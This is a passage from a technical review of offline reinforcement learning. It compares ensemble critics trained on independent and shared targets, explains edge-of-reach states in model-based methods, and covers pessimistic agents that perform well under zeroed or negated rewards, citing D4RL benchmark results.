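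$$\text{independent: } BCR - \mathrm{Std}_i(B e_i), \qquad \text{shared: } BCR - B\,\mathrm{Std}_i(e_i).$$

The first term, $BCR$, is the value without pessimism and is the same in both. Multiplying by $B$ performs the backup, which carries quantities from later steps to earlier ones. With independent targets, the algorithm backs up each critic's errors and then measures their spread, whereas with shared targets it measures the spread at each step and then backs that up. Under shared targets, the critics' own spread is $\mathrm{Std}_i(e_i)$ after every round, so it never reflects uncertainty about later steps.

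The shared penalty can turn into a bonus because $B$ may contain negative weights, whereas the independent penalty is a standard deviation and can't be negative. Suppose two next pairs contribute to an estimate with weights 1 and −0.6, and their spreads are 1 and 3. The shared penalty is 1 × 1 − 0.6 × 3 = −0.8, and subtracting it raises the estimate by 0.8. The independent penalty is the standard deviation of $e_1 - 0.6e_2$, which is about 2.1 if the two errors are uncorrelated and between 0.8 and 2.8 whatever their correlation.

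Extrapolation naturally produces negative weights. If a straight line passes through values recorded at torques of 0.2 and 0.4, its prediction at 0.5 is 1.5 times the second value minus 0.5 times the first. Lowering the value at 0.2 therefore raises the prediction at 0.5. In the same way, a penalty that lowers one target can raise a prediction elsewhere.

By the same formulas, shared targets can fail by being far too pessimistic as well as by adding a bonus. If all the weights are positive, the shared penalty is at least as large as the independent one, because the standard deviation of a sum never exceeds the sum of the standard deviations. For example, on a long route with γ = 0.99, backup weights of 1, 0.99, 0.99² and so on, and the same spread σ at every step, the shared penalty is 100σ. The independent penalty is only about 7σ if the errors at different steps are uncorrelated, since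 errors of opposite sign partly cancel, and 100σ if they are perfectly correlated.

### How often a bonus appears

Ghasemipour and colleagues simulated linear critics, which obey the same formulas, to look for cases where the shared penalty becomes a bonus. States and actions each had 30 dimensions, and all their entries and the rewards came from a standard normal distribution. Each dataset had five episodes of five steps, and the discount factor was 0.5. In each next state, the evaluated policy repeated the action recorded one step earlier. The researchers generated 1,000 datasets and discarded those for which the values might diverge. In 221 runs, the penalty was a bonus for at least one next state-action pair.

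So the problem doesn't require a contrived case. The count is weaker evidence of how much the problem matters in practice, because a run was counted even if only one of its 25 next pairs received a bonus. The setting also makes extrapolation more likely, since each critic has 60 weights and only 25 transitions to fit them.

A second toy problem gave a milder result. A point moves along a line from −1 to 1 and earns a reward near the right end. The dataset leaves out the middle third, and the policy always moves right. An ideal measure would show little uncertainty to the right of the gap and much more to the left, because a point starting on the left has to cross it. The spread of 64 independently trained critics had this shape. But shared targets also seemed to approximate the independent critics' lower bound well, whether the shared targets used the minimum or the mean minus the spread.

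On the same problem, Ghasemipour and colleagues widened the networks from 32 units to 32,768, using the scaling that the theorem assumes. The spread shrank and lost its expected pattern. They suspect this is because networks in that limit don't learn features from the data. With a different scaling that permits feature learning, even the widest networks kept the pattern. The theorem identifies a real flaw in shared targets but doesn't explain why independent critics work well at ordinary widths.

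### The MSG algorithm

MSG creates N critics with separate networks, each with its own slowly updated copy, and repeats three steps:

1. For each critic, compute the target $y_i = r + \gamma Q_{\theta'_i}(s',a')$ from that critic's own copy.
2. Update each critic to reduce its squared error plus α times a regularizer.
3. Update the actor toward actions with a high $m(s,a) - \beta\,\sigma(s,a)$.

REDQ applies its penalty in the targets but not in the actor's objective, and MSG does the reverse. MSG's main experiments set β, the number of standard deviations subtracted, to 4 and 8. Taking a minimum over critics can't practically produce penalties this large, since matching eight standard deviations would take more than 10¹³ critics. Such large multipliers also suggest that the spread among critics isn't a usable measure of error until its scale is tuned.

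The regularizer, adapted from conservative Q-learning (CQL), compares an action $\hat a$ drawn from the current policy with the recorded action $a$ in the same state, and averages the difference in value over the dataset:

$$\mathcal{H}_i = \mathrm{mean}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[Q_i(s,\hat a) - Q_i(s,a)\right].$$

Reducing it favours recorded actions over the policy's own, regardless of how much the critics disagree. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that it can be necessary when the data are narrow, such as recordings of an expert only. An ensemble has to estimate the values of unseen actions from the recorded ones, which provide little basis for doing so if none of them are bad. They found that it can also be necessary in tasks such as Hopper or Walker2d, where a small deviation can lead to a fall.

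### Results in the ant mazes

The ant mazes are a natural test because an action's value there depends on events hundreds of steps away. Ghasemipour and colleagues trained MSG five times per setting and reported results for the best combination of α and β on each dataset. The table compares MSG's scores with published scores for CQL and implicit Q-learning (IQL), which avoids evaluating actions outside the data.

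| Dataset | CQL | IQL | MSG, 4 critics | MSG, 64 critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 74.0 | 87.5 | 98.6 | 97.8 |
| Small maze, diverse | 84.0 | 62.2 | 76.6 | 81.8 |
| Medium, play | 61.2 | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
| Medium, diverse | 53.7 | 70.0 | 83.0 | 88.6 |
| Large, play | 15.8 | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| Large, diverse | 14.9 | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

Extra critics helped most in the large mazes. With 64 critics on the large-play data, the best setting had α = 0, so the pessimism came from the ensemble's spread alone. With 64 critics on the other five datasets, and with four critics on all six, the best setting included the regularizer.

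The rewards were also rescaled, to −2 for an ordinary step and +2 at the goal. With γ = 0.99 and a goal 300 steps away, this widens the gap in value between reaching the goal and never reaching it from about 0.05 to about 10. The penalty in Theorem 3.1 doesn't depend on the rewards, so larger rewards make it relatively weaker.

To test the effect of independence, Ghasemipour and colleagues changed two lines of MSG's code so that all critics shared a target. The target was the mean minus the spread in one version and the minimum in the other. Both versions failed completely in the medium and large mazes, with four critics and with 64. This matches the zero scores of SAC-N and EDAC in these mazes. *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2023) reports that its own attempts with those two methods did no better.

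That paper's method, however, performed on par with ensemble methods, including MSG, in the ant mazes without using an ensemble. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) likewise reports good scores there without a large ensemble. Independent critics are therefore not the only way to solve these tasks.

### Cheap ensembles fail offline

Sixty-four separate critics are expensive. MSG with 64 critics trained at 0.11 times the speed of a single regularized critic. Ghasemipour and colleagues tried three cheaper designs that work well in ordinary supervised learning:

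- Multi-head ensembles share all layers except the last, which has one output per member.
- Multi-input multi-output networks take several copies of the input and return several predictions, with the layers in between shared.
- Batch ensembles share each weight matrix, and every member rescales its inputs and outputs with its own vectors.

A 64-member multi-head ensemble ran at 0.88 times the speed of a single critic. The compute-saving designs were competitive on the locomotion tasks, and batch ensembles did best among them. In the ant mazes, these designs were very unreliable and failed for most settings of α and β, again with both four and 64 members.

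These results contrast with DroQ, which replaced REDQ's ten critics with two dropout critics and performed almost as well. REDQ's ensemble is there to control bias while new data arrive, and networks with shared weights can apparently do that. MSG depends on critics whose predictions differ on inputs the data don't cover. Sharing layers probably makes those predictions too similar, although the experiments didn't measure this.

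### Bonus or excess pessimism?

A bonus may not be why shared targets fail in the ant mazes. In *Towards Robust Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Uncertainty and Smoothness*, Wen, Yu and colleagues (2023) give the opposite explanation, that shared targets are too pessimistic there, which makes it harder to learn a better policy than the recorded one. Their method, RO2O, therefore uses independent targets in the ant mazes and a shared minimum on locomotion. With ten critics, it scored 61.3 on the large-play data and 65.3 on the large-diverse data before any online training. RO2O also smooths its critics and policy and penalizes values near the recorded states, so independence isn't the only possible reason for its success.

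Wen and colleagues don't measure the excess pessimism, but the long-route calculation supports their argument. A minimum over four critics subtracts about one standard deviation per step, or 103σ over the route. With uncorrelated errors, MSG subtracts only 57σ even at β = 8. A shared mean-minus-spread target with β = 4 would subtract 400σ. Real errors at neighbouring steps are surely correlated, which narrows the gap. A fair test of shared targets in the mazes would still include much smaller values of β.

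Recent methods also use the shared formulation, so researchers evidently haven't accepted that it is unusable. *Optimal Transport Q-Learning for Flow Policy Steering and Acceleration* (2026) trains ten critics on a shared mean-minus-spread target, with a spread coefficient of only 0.5 on the ant mazes of OGBench, a newer offline benchmark, and 0 on the humanoid mazes. *GEM* (2026) also trains every critic toward one target and uses the lowest of their values.

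### Locomotion tells a different story

The case for independence is much weaker on D4RL's locomotion tasks. Ghasemipour and colleagues write that a shared minimum with four critics was on par with MSG, though their appendix describes it as much worse than MSG and no better than a single critic. The shared mean-minus-spread target did worse than using no ensemble. With 64 critics, the shared minimum's performance dropped significantly on seven of 12 datasets, while MSG's didn't change.

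That drop seems to conflict with SAC-N, which needed hundreds of critics on Hopper, but both findings can hold if N mainly sets the strength of the penalty. SAC-N needed only 10 critics on HalfCheetah, so a fixed 64 could easily be too many for some datasets and too few for others. MSG can keep N fixed and adjust β instead, which is a practical advantage even if the shared minimum is a sound target.

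A shared minimum also doesn't always need a huge ensemble. Nikulin and colleagues kept SAC-N's shared target but used larger batches, and obtained a better average score than both SAC-N and EDAC. RO2O, which uses a shared minimum over ten critics, scored 105.0 on Hopper's medium data, slightly more than SAC-N with 500 critics. EDAC also led the locomotion rerun by Tarasov and colleagues. MSG was only competitive with CQL on the locomotion tasks, and was more sensitive than CQL to its settings on Hopper and Walker2d.

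Shared targets seem adequate when a good policy stays close to the recorded behaviour. Independent targets matter more when value estimates must propagate over many steps and across several recorded trajectories. However, the need to stitch trajectories together doesn't by itself make a shared minimum fail, since SAC-N uses one and succeeds in the flat mazes of Maze2D.

### Other uses of independent targets

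*Spurious Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2021) combined the two ideas in a method called SCORE. Each critic bootstraps from its own slowly updated copy, and the target also subtracts the ensemble's spread. SCORE worked well with five critics, while three gave unreliable estimates and more than five brought little improvement. Replacing the penalty with a minimum shared by all the critics lowered performance, especially on medium-replay data. This replacement changed both the form of the penalty and whether the critics shared a target, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of either change alone.

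On narrow data, SCORE also needs an extra term, which rewards the actor for imitating recorded actions. The weight of this term decays during training. Without the term, the critics' spread on Hopper's medium data rose rapidly and then swung between enormous values. Deng and colleagues explain that the term keeps the policy near the data until the critics have learned enough for their disagreement to be useful. SCORE's need for this term and MSG's need for a regularizer are good evidence that independent training alone doesn't make disagreement reliable.

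In online reinforcement learning, shared targets can work better than independent ones. *Reducing Variance in Temporal-Difference Value Estimation via Ensemble of Deep Networks* (2022) introduces MeanQ, which uses the ensemble's mean in every target, and compares it with methods in which each critic bootstraps from itself. The paper finds that the benefit of averaging outweighs the possible gain in exploration from independent critics. Averaging makes the targets less noisy, but it also removes differences between critics that MSG relies on.

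*Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues, 2025) more directly supports the idea that disagreement should accumulate over future steps. It extends the infinite-width theory to independent critics that train by gradient descent on bootstrapped targets, and derives UVU, a substitute for the ensemble that needs less compute. UVU starts from a fixed random network $g$ and creates artificial rewards $g(s,a) - \gamma g(s',a')$, for which $g$ is the exact value function. A second network is then trained to learn that value function by bootstrapping. It can recover $g$ if the data cover everything the policy will do. If the policy later enters a gap in the data, the second network can't recover $g$, and the error shows up at earlier steps too.

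In the infinite-width limit, half the expected squared error equals the variance of an ensemble of independent critics. If a UVU model has M outputs on top of shared hidden layers, its estimate has the same distribution as the variance among M + 1 separate critics. Shared layers therefore don't rule out good uncertainty estimates in principle, despite the failures in the ant mazes.

Zanger and colleagues tested UVU in a grid world where an agent has to open a door of a given colour. The recorded policy was an expert that systematically failed at certain tasks, such as opening doors on the north wall. Before starting, the agent could reject a fixed number of colours and then had to attempt one of the others. On the largest grids, rejecting colours at random gave an average return of 3.39. Rejecting the ones with the most uncertain values gave 4.64 with three critics, 6.53 with 35 critics and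 6.72 with UVU. A method that measured only the novelty of the current situation scored 2.25, worse than random rejection. Under Theorem 3.1, the spread between critics with shared targets also doesn't account for later steps, so it should do poorly at this task, but the experiment didn't include such an ensemble. The agents also used uncertainty only to choose among tasks, whereas training an actor against the penalty would also push it toward places where the penalty is too small.

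## The view that pessimism helps for reasons other than locating errors

Penalized methods usually score higher than the same methods without a penalty. Two papers offer explanations that don't assume the penalty is large where the critic or the dynamics model is wrong. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) attributes the benefit of penalizing model uncertainty to a side effect of short rollouts. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) shows that pessimistic agents can behave well on some datasets even when every reward in the data is zero and their values therefore contain no information about the task.

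### States that supply targets but never receive updates

Model-based offline methods generate experience in rollouts of k steps, each starting from a recorded state. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) describes a tradeoff in choosing k, since the critic bootstraps often and its biases accumulate when rollouts are short, while the model's errors accumulate when they are long. Most methods use a few steps.

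Suppose four states A, B, C and D lie in a row, and every action moves a robot one state to the right. The dataset contains states A and B, and rollouts last two steps. The only possible rollouts are then A→B→C and B→C→D, which give the critic these transitions:

| Transition | State that gets an update | State that supplies the target |
|---|---|---|
| A→B | A | B |
| B→C | B | C |
| C→D | C | D |

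C is the last state of one rollout but the middle state of the other, so its value gets updated. No transition starts at D, so its value is never updated and any error in it goes uncorrected, even though that value enters the target for C and, through C, affects the targets for B and A. Sims and colleagues call D an edge-of-reach state, meaning that some policy reaches it at step k but no policy reaches it earlier.

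Suppose all rewards are 0 and the critic starts with a value of 10 for D. With γ = 0.99, the updates pull C toward 9.9, B toward 9.8 and A toward 9.7. In a table of values, the errors would stop growing there. In a neural network, an update that raises C's value can also raise D's. If the network's value for D stays 5% above its value for C, each round of updates multiplies both by 0.99 × 1.05, or about 1.04, and they grow without limit. The actor makes this worse by picking the most overrated action at D and, where it has a choice of routes, by heading for D.

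This is the out-of-distribution action problem with states in place of actions. Model rollouts use the current policy's actions, so the critic trains on those actions. But cutting the rollouts short leaves some next states $s'$ that never appear as the starting state $s$ of a transition.

### Taking away the model's errors

If the purpose of the penalty is to guard against errors in the model, a perfect model should make it unnecessary. Sims and colleagues tested this by replacing the learned model with the simulator's true dynamics and keeping everything else the same, including the short rollouts. An exact model has no uncertainty, so the penalties in MOPO, MOReL and MOBILE all become zero. All three methods then reduce to SAC with two critics, trained on short rollouts of perfect data. The last column of the table gives results for RAVL, which they designed for this problem.

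| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | No penalty, true dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 71.7 | 72.2 | 77.3 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 103.9 | 71.5 | 101.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |
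| Walker2d, medium-replay | 89.9 | 7.9 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |

Replacing the learned model with the true dynamics made the result far worse on most of the Hopper and Walker2d datasets. Sims and colleagues write that existing methods "completely fail" under the true dynamics, which is fair for five of the nine datasets but not for HalfCheetah, where two of the three scores hardly changed. On Walker2d's medium-expert data, they also mixed the learned model's predictions with the true ones in varying proportions. MOPO failed as the mixture became more accurate, even though they tried penalty weights from 1 to 200.

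None of this contradicts MOPO's guarantee, which assumes complete rollouts. The test shows that training on short rollouts needs some protection even when the model is perfect. The test removed all model errors, so it can't rule out that the penalty also helps against them when they are present.

When training used the learned model with no penalty, the critic's values passed 10¹⁰ on Walker2d's medium-expert data. With γ = 0.99, values that large would require rewards of about 10⁸ per step, but the model's predicted rewards averaged 3.96, the same as the true ones. The predicted and true averages were also close on HalfCheetah's medium data (4.89 and 5.01) and Hopper's medium-replay data (2.37 and 2.44). So the policy had not found places where the model predicts absurdly high rewards.

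That comparison is incomplete, because a model can also be wrong about the next state. It might predict an impossible posture for the robot, one on which the critic has never trained. The runaway values would still come from bootstrapping, but a model error would have led to them, so a penalty on model uncertainty would be a sensible defence.

### Correcting 0.4% of the states

To test the cause directly, Sims and colleagues built a task in which a point moves around a plane and each action adds a displacement to its position. Rollouts use the exact dynamics, start in a central square and last 10 steps instead of the full 30. The policy improved for about 25 epochs (rounds of collecting data and training), then began to drift toward places it had never visited. By about epoch 160 it was reaching edge-of-reach states. The values then exploded, and the final policy moved toward an arbitrary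 spot at the edge regardless of reward.

They then repeated the experiment, inserting the correct values only at edge-of-reach states. This affected 0.4% of the states over training, and the agent learned the task. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation because the experiment changed only the suspected cause.

It is harder to say how common such states are on Hopper or Walker2d. The definition requires that no policy can reach the state early, but a model with Gaussian noise gives every state some small probability of being reached at every step. For such models, Sims and colleagues relax "cannot reach" to "very unlikely to reach", so whether a state qualifies is a matter of degree.

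### RAVL moves the penalty from the model to the critics

RAVL (reach-aware value learning) drops the penalty on model uncertainty and instead trains its critics toward the lowest value in the ensemble, as in SAC-N, with EDAC's diversity term added. Ten critics were enough on every D4RL dataset except Hopper's medium-expert data, which needed 30. On the plane, the critics' values varied much more at edge-of-reach states than elsewhere, and RAVL did about as well as the agent that had correct values inserted.

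Taking the minimum over the critics penalizes different things in RAVL and SAC-N. SAC-N's critics train on recorded actions, so they disagree about actions unlike the recorded ones. RAVL's critics train on rollouts of the current policy, so their training covers that policy's actions but not states that occur only at the end of a rollout. RAVL's policy can therefore depart more freely from the recorded behaviour. This seems to help most on HalfCheetah, where RAVL scored 78.7 on the medium data and 74.9 on medium-replay, against 65.9 and 61.3 for EDAC. The averages over 12 datasets with learned models are much closer, at 77.3 for RAVL, 76.0 for EDAC and 80.0 for MOBILE.

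Sims and colleagues present RAVL as a method that won't break as models improve. Its scores under the true dynamics support this claim, but they retuned the diversity weight for that test, raising it from 1 to 200 on Walker2d's medium-expert data. The methods without a penalty had no equivalent setting to adjust.

This argument supports penalizing critic disagreement, because critics disagree at states where they have not been trained, and lowering the value there prevents the collapse. It gives less support to using model disagreement as its designers intended, as a measure of the model's error. Sims and colleagues suggest that penalizing model disagreement helps by accident, because a model's uncertainty tends to grow with distance from the data, and edge-of-reach states also tend to lie far from the data.

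### When the model really is wrong

To support this reading, Sims and colleagues compared MOPO's penalty with the variance of RAVL's critics at the same points. The correlation was 0.49 on Hopper's medium-replay data, 0.43 on Walker2d's medium-expert data and 0.27 on HalfCheetah's medium data. A defender of model penalties can accept these numbers and still argue that a penalty which rises away from the data reduces both problems, whatever its derivation. But the correlations are modest. Their squares imply that critic variance accounts for at most a quarter of the variation in MOPO's penalty, so most of that variation reflects something else or is noise.

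Pessimism could also guard against model errors, but D4RL is a poor benchmark for testing this because its learned models are very accurate over a few steps. Sims and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend combining RAVL with a model penalty where errors are larger. They did so in their experiments with camera images, where prediction is harder, and kept a penalty on model disagreement because it improved RAVL's scores. Even with it, RAVL averaged 37.6 against 35.5 for the method it builds on, a gap much smaller than the variation between runs.

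*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* supports the edge-of-reach account, since it finds that long rollouts curb the overestimation that makes short ones fail without a penalty. Yet adding a penalty on model disagreement to those long rollouts raised the score on Hopper's medium data from 54.2 to 105.8. Long rollouts should already have removed most edge-of-reach states, so the penalty probably did more than correct for them. This evidence is limited, because the rollouts still stop wherever the models disagree too much, and a small penalty made almost no difference on average across all 12 locomotion datasets.

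### Good behaviour from the wrong rewards

The second argument also applies to model-free methods, and it concerns the data more than the algorithm. Li and colleagues took 15 D4RL locomotion datasets and replaced the rewards with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the negated true rewards. They trained standard offline algorithms on the altered data and evaluated the resulting policies on the true reward. The study took about 16,000 training runs, including those for other benchmarks and tuning.

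The table gives scores for ATAC (adversarially trained actor-critic). Its critic is trained to rate the policy as low as possible relative to the recorded behaviour while still roughly fitting the data. Each ATAC and imitation score is an average of ten runs.

| Dataset | Recorded behaviour | Imitation | True rewards | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random | 1.2 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
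| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker2d, medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 40.7 | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

On Hopper's medium data, the agent trained with all rewards set to zero beat both imitation and the agent trained on the true rewards. Hopper's reward consists mostly of a bonus for each step upright and a bonus for forward speed, so negating it favours falling over at once. ATAC's policy trained on the negated rewards still stayed up for an average of 998 steps out of a maximum of 1,000, compared with an average of 457 in the recorded episodes.

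### Why staying in the data can be enough

Li and colleagues explain this with two ingredients. The first is what they call the survival instinct, a tendency of pessimistic algorithms to favour policies that can remain within the data for a long time. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a constrained problem,

$$\max_\pi V^\pi_{\tilde r} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^\infty \gamma^t\, c(s_t,a_t)\right] \le 0,$$

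where $\tilde r$ is whatever reward the dataset contains, $V^\pi_{\tilde r}$ is the policy's return under that reward, and $c(s,a)$ is 1 for a state-action pair outside the data and 0 inside. The constraint says that the policy must never leave the data. The proof relies on the fact that the data don't determine any reward outside their coverage. A pessimistic algorithm has to do well under every reward function that matches the recorded labels, including one with a huge negative reward everywhere else, and under that function leaving the data is always a mistake.

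Pessimism can override a reward that favors the wrong behavior. Suppose each upright step gives a reward of −1, with γ = 0.99. Staying up forever is worth −100, while falling after 50 steps is worth −39.5 if nothing follows, so an ordinary reward maximizer would fall. Now suppose the states after a fall are absent from the data and the critic values them at −200, which ATAC's limits on its targets allow. Falling is then worth −39.5 − 0.605 × 200, or about −160, and the best policy is to stay upright.

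The second ingredient is a bias in the data. When the rewards are zero, every policy that stays within the data looks equally good, so the result depends on how those policies behave. In Hopper's medium data, an episode's return is almost proportional to its length, because the robot keeps earning reward for hopping until it falls. A policy that stays within such data for 1,000 steps has to hop well. Plain imitation lacks this benefit because it also copies the actions that led to falls.

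The mechanism works only if falls are missing from the data, and Li and colleagues deleted the last transition of every Hopper and Walker2d episode that ended in a fall. Without the deletion, falling would have been a recorded outcome with no further penalty, and the agent could have satisfied the constraint by falling. The deletion therefore gives the agent information about the task even when the rewards don't. It explains most of the gap between zero and true rewards on Hopper's random data, where the deletion alone raised the true-reward score from 5.6 to 18.8. It doesn't explain why zero rewards beat the true ones on Hopper's medium data, where ATAC scored 88.1 with the true rewards and the same deletion, still below the 94.0 with zero rewards.

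The true reward also influences the results through tuning. Li and colleagues chose the strength of the pessimism separately for each dataset and each kind of reward, based on how trial runs scored on the true reward. A developer without the true reward couldn't tune this way.

### Where the rewards matter

On HalfCheetah every episode lasts exactly 1,000 steps, so episode length carries no information. With the wrong rewards, ATAC did no better than imitation on the medium data and fell below the average of the recorded episodes on the medium-expert data. A policy can also stay within the varied medium-replay data for Hopper and Walker2d in many ways, most of them mediocre, and there the true rewards helped a great deal. Broader data increase both the benefit of the true reward and the harm from a wrong one.

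The results also varied by algorithm. PSPI, which is provably pessimistic like ATAC, gave similar results to it. Implicit Q-learning was less robust but often matched imitation. The decision transformer, which predicts actions from past experience and a desired return, hardly responded to the rewards. Deleting the falls from Walker2d's medium data, rather than using wrong rewards, appears to have caused conservative Q-learning to fail there, since it then scored only 2.1 even with the true rewards, compared with 2.0, 1.2 and 14.5 with the three wrong ones.

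The effect also appears in Meta-World, a benchmark in which a robot arm manipulates objects. Li and colleagues tested 15 of its tasks. When the task was to insert a peg, ATAC succeeded in 92% of attempts after training on negated rewards and 82% with the true ones, while imitation succeeded in 58%. But when the task was to open a drawer, imitation succeeded in 88% of attempts, against 72% for ATAC with true rewards and 35% with all rewards set to zero. Here, too, the way episodes end matters. Li and colleagues modified the tasks so that success ends the episode, which the algorithm treats as staying at the goal forever, while failed attempts end after 500 steps. They note that the original tasks, whose episodes all have the same length, generally wouldn't have this length bias.

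They recommend training with wrong rewards as a control for benchmark results, which helps in interpreting the scores of ensemble methods. SAC-N matched the online expert on Hopper's medium data, but ATAC reached 94.0 there without any rewards, so a score near 100 on this dataset is weak evidence that the critics' values are accurate. HalfCheetah's medium data are a better test. SAC-N scored 67.5 there, while the wrong-reward agents scored at most about 43, which is what imitation achieves. Avoiding unfamiliar states can't account for that difference, so SAC-N must have used the rewards to find better actions.

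The wrong-reward agents also show that a policy can score well even when its critic's values are inaccurate. An agent trained on negated rewards on Hopper's medium data earns a high true return and stays close to the data, yet its critic gives low values to the behaviour that earns that return. Comparing policies by such a critic's values would be misleading. This result doesn't establish how accurate the values are when the rewards are correct.

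### Do ensemble penalties have the same effect?

None of the five algorithms that Li and colleagues tested gets its pessimism mainly from a large ensemble. Their theory covers idealized versions of MOPO and MOReL, but they left experiments on model-based methods to future work.

Theory gives good reason to expect something similar. In the wide-network analysis of MSG, the spread among independent critics doesn't depend on the rewards. If all rewards are zero, only the penalty distinguishes one action from another, so the actor moves toward actions on which the critics agree. The penalty in the linear theory of Jin and colleagues doesn't depend on the rewards either. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026), which builds on that theory, notes that the penalty depends only on which states and actions the dataset contains, and argues from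 this that pessimism keeps the policy within the data whatever the reward labels.

The most closely related experiments are less encouraging. *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption* (2023) corrupted part of the data in the medium-replay datasets. With randomly corrupted rewards on Walker2d, EDAC scored 1.2 and MSG 9.3, while imitation scored 16.0 and implicit Q-learning 56.0. On another task, MSG beat imitation, 42.1 to 19.5, but EDAC scored 6.4. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2023) likewise found that SAC-N, EDAC and MSG performed poorly and were unstable under adversarial corruption. In some runs, the scores of SAC-N and EDAC rose and then dropped sharply, which the paper attributes to bootstrapping.

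These results don't refute the survival instinct in ensembles. Medium-replay data are also where wrong rewards hurt ATAC, and corrupting some labels does different damage from replacing them all. A few transitions with inflated rewards create false peaks inside the data, where critics agree and the penalty is small, while setting every reward to zero creates no peaks. Still, EDAC failed to copy the expert in a pen-twirling task, where staying within the data would have been enough for a high score. On present evidence, ensemble penalties probably pull policies toward the data, but not reliably enough to make the rewards unimportant.

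### Is staying near the data the point?

A defender can reply that the penalty was meant to pull the policy toward the data. Predictions are generally more accurate where there are data, so the critic can judge the value of a policy that stays there. *Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Actions* (2024) provides some support from a related problem, in which the reward is a model fitted to preferences between behaviours. When the method restricted the policy to actions that the dataset supports, the learned reward and the true reward rose and fell together during training. With weaker restrictions, they sometimes moved in opposite directions.

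The tendency to stay close to the recorded data can be useful in itself. Li and colleagues deleted every unsafe transition from 16 datasets of simulated navigation tasks and ran ATAC on the rest, with no safety constraint in the algorithm. ATAC stayed within the safety limit on about half of the tasks, roughly comparable with algorithms designed for safety, though it did badly on all four tasks that involve driving in circles. They also warn that if the recorded behaviour is harmful or biased, correcting the rewards may not be enough to stop the algorithm from reproducing it.

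However, accepting this reply means giving up part of An and colleagues' original case for ensembles. A general pull toward the data penalizes unfamiliar actions even when their values are easy to predict, and high scores on Hopper don't show that an ensemble can avoid doing so.

The best evidence that pessimism does more than pull a policy toward recorded behaviour comes from tasks that no policy can solve by staying with that behaviour. On one of these, the HalfCheetah jumping task, MOPO far outperformed the best recorded episode, so the survival instinct can't be the whole explanation. MOPO failed on this task without its penalty, but runaway values at edge-of-reach states could have caused that failure as easily as errors in the model, and Sims and colleagues did not include the task in their test with the true dynamics.

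## The view that uncertainty should be explored, not penalized

A policy that stays near the data never tests whether there are better options outside it. *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (Ghosh, Ajay et al., 2022) treats ensemble members as a sample of possible environments, all consistent with the dataset. The best policy is then the one with the highest average return across those environments. Because the policy observes the results of its actions, it can also infer which environment it is in during an episode and adapt.

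Their motivating example is a driver whose data come mostly from main roads, with a few trips down a side street that looks shorter. A policy that ignores uncertainty takes the side street and may get stuck there. A penalized policy always takes the main road. An adaptive policy tries the side street and turns back if it meets heavy traffic.

### Worst case and average case

Let $J(\pi,m)$ be the return of policy π in environment $m$, and let $\mathfrak{M}_{\mathcal D}$ be the set of environments that agree with the dataset $\mathcal D$. The strict conservative objective and the Bayesian objective are

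$$\max_\pi \min_{m \in \mathfrak{M}_{\mathcal D}} J(\pi,m) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_{m \sim P(m|\mathcal D)}\left[J(\pi,m)\right].$$

The posterior $P(m|\mathcal D)$ is the probability of each environment $m$ given the data $\mathcal D$. Uncertainty penalties like MOPO's are a softer form of the worst-case objective.

Suppose only two environments are possible. Policy A earns 100 in the first and 20 in the second, while policy B earns 40 in both. Policy B is better under the worst-case objective, but policy A is better under the Bayesian objective if the first environment has a probability above 1/4. The Bayesian choice therefore depends on how accurate the probabilities are.

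Ghosh and colleagues show that the Bayesian objective equals the expected return in a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a problem in which the agent cannot see the full state. They call this problem the epistemic POMDP. Each episode takes place in one environment drawn from the posterior, and the agent is not told which. For example, a robot may have perfect readings of its joints and still not know how the ground ahead behaves. The best policy generally needs memory, because earlier transitions are evidence about the hidden environment.

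A corridor example shows how much memory can matter. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor and must reach an exit in as few steps as possible. The exit is $n$ steps away at one end, but the data don't show which end. An agent with memory can walk $n$ steps one way and, if it finds no exit, $2n$ steps back, which takes $2n$ steps on average. An agent without memory has fixed odds of going left or right at each position, and Ghosh and colleagues prove that it needs at least about $n^2/2$ steps on average. For $n = 50$, the averages are 100 steps with memory and at least about 1,250 without, a gap that more pessimism can't close.

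### A bandit with one unseen arm

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* illustrates the argument with a two-armed bandit, in which an agent repeatedly chooses which of two arms to pull. Each pull gives a reward of 1 or 0, and an episode lasts 100 pulls. The dataset contains 1,000 pulls of the first arm, which gives a reward of 1 half the time, and none of the second. An ensemble of reward models trained on these data disagreed about ten times as much on the second arm as on the first.

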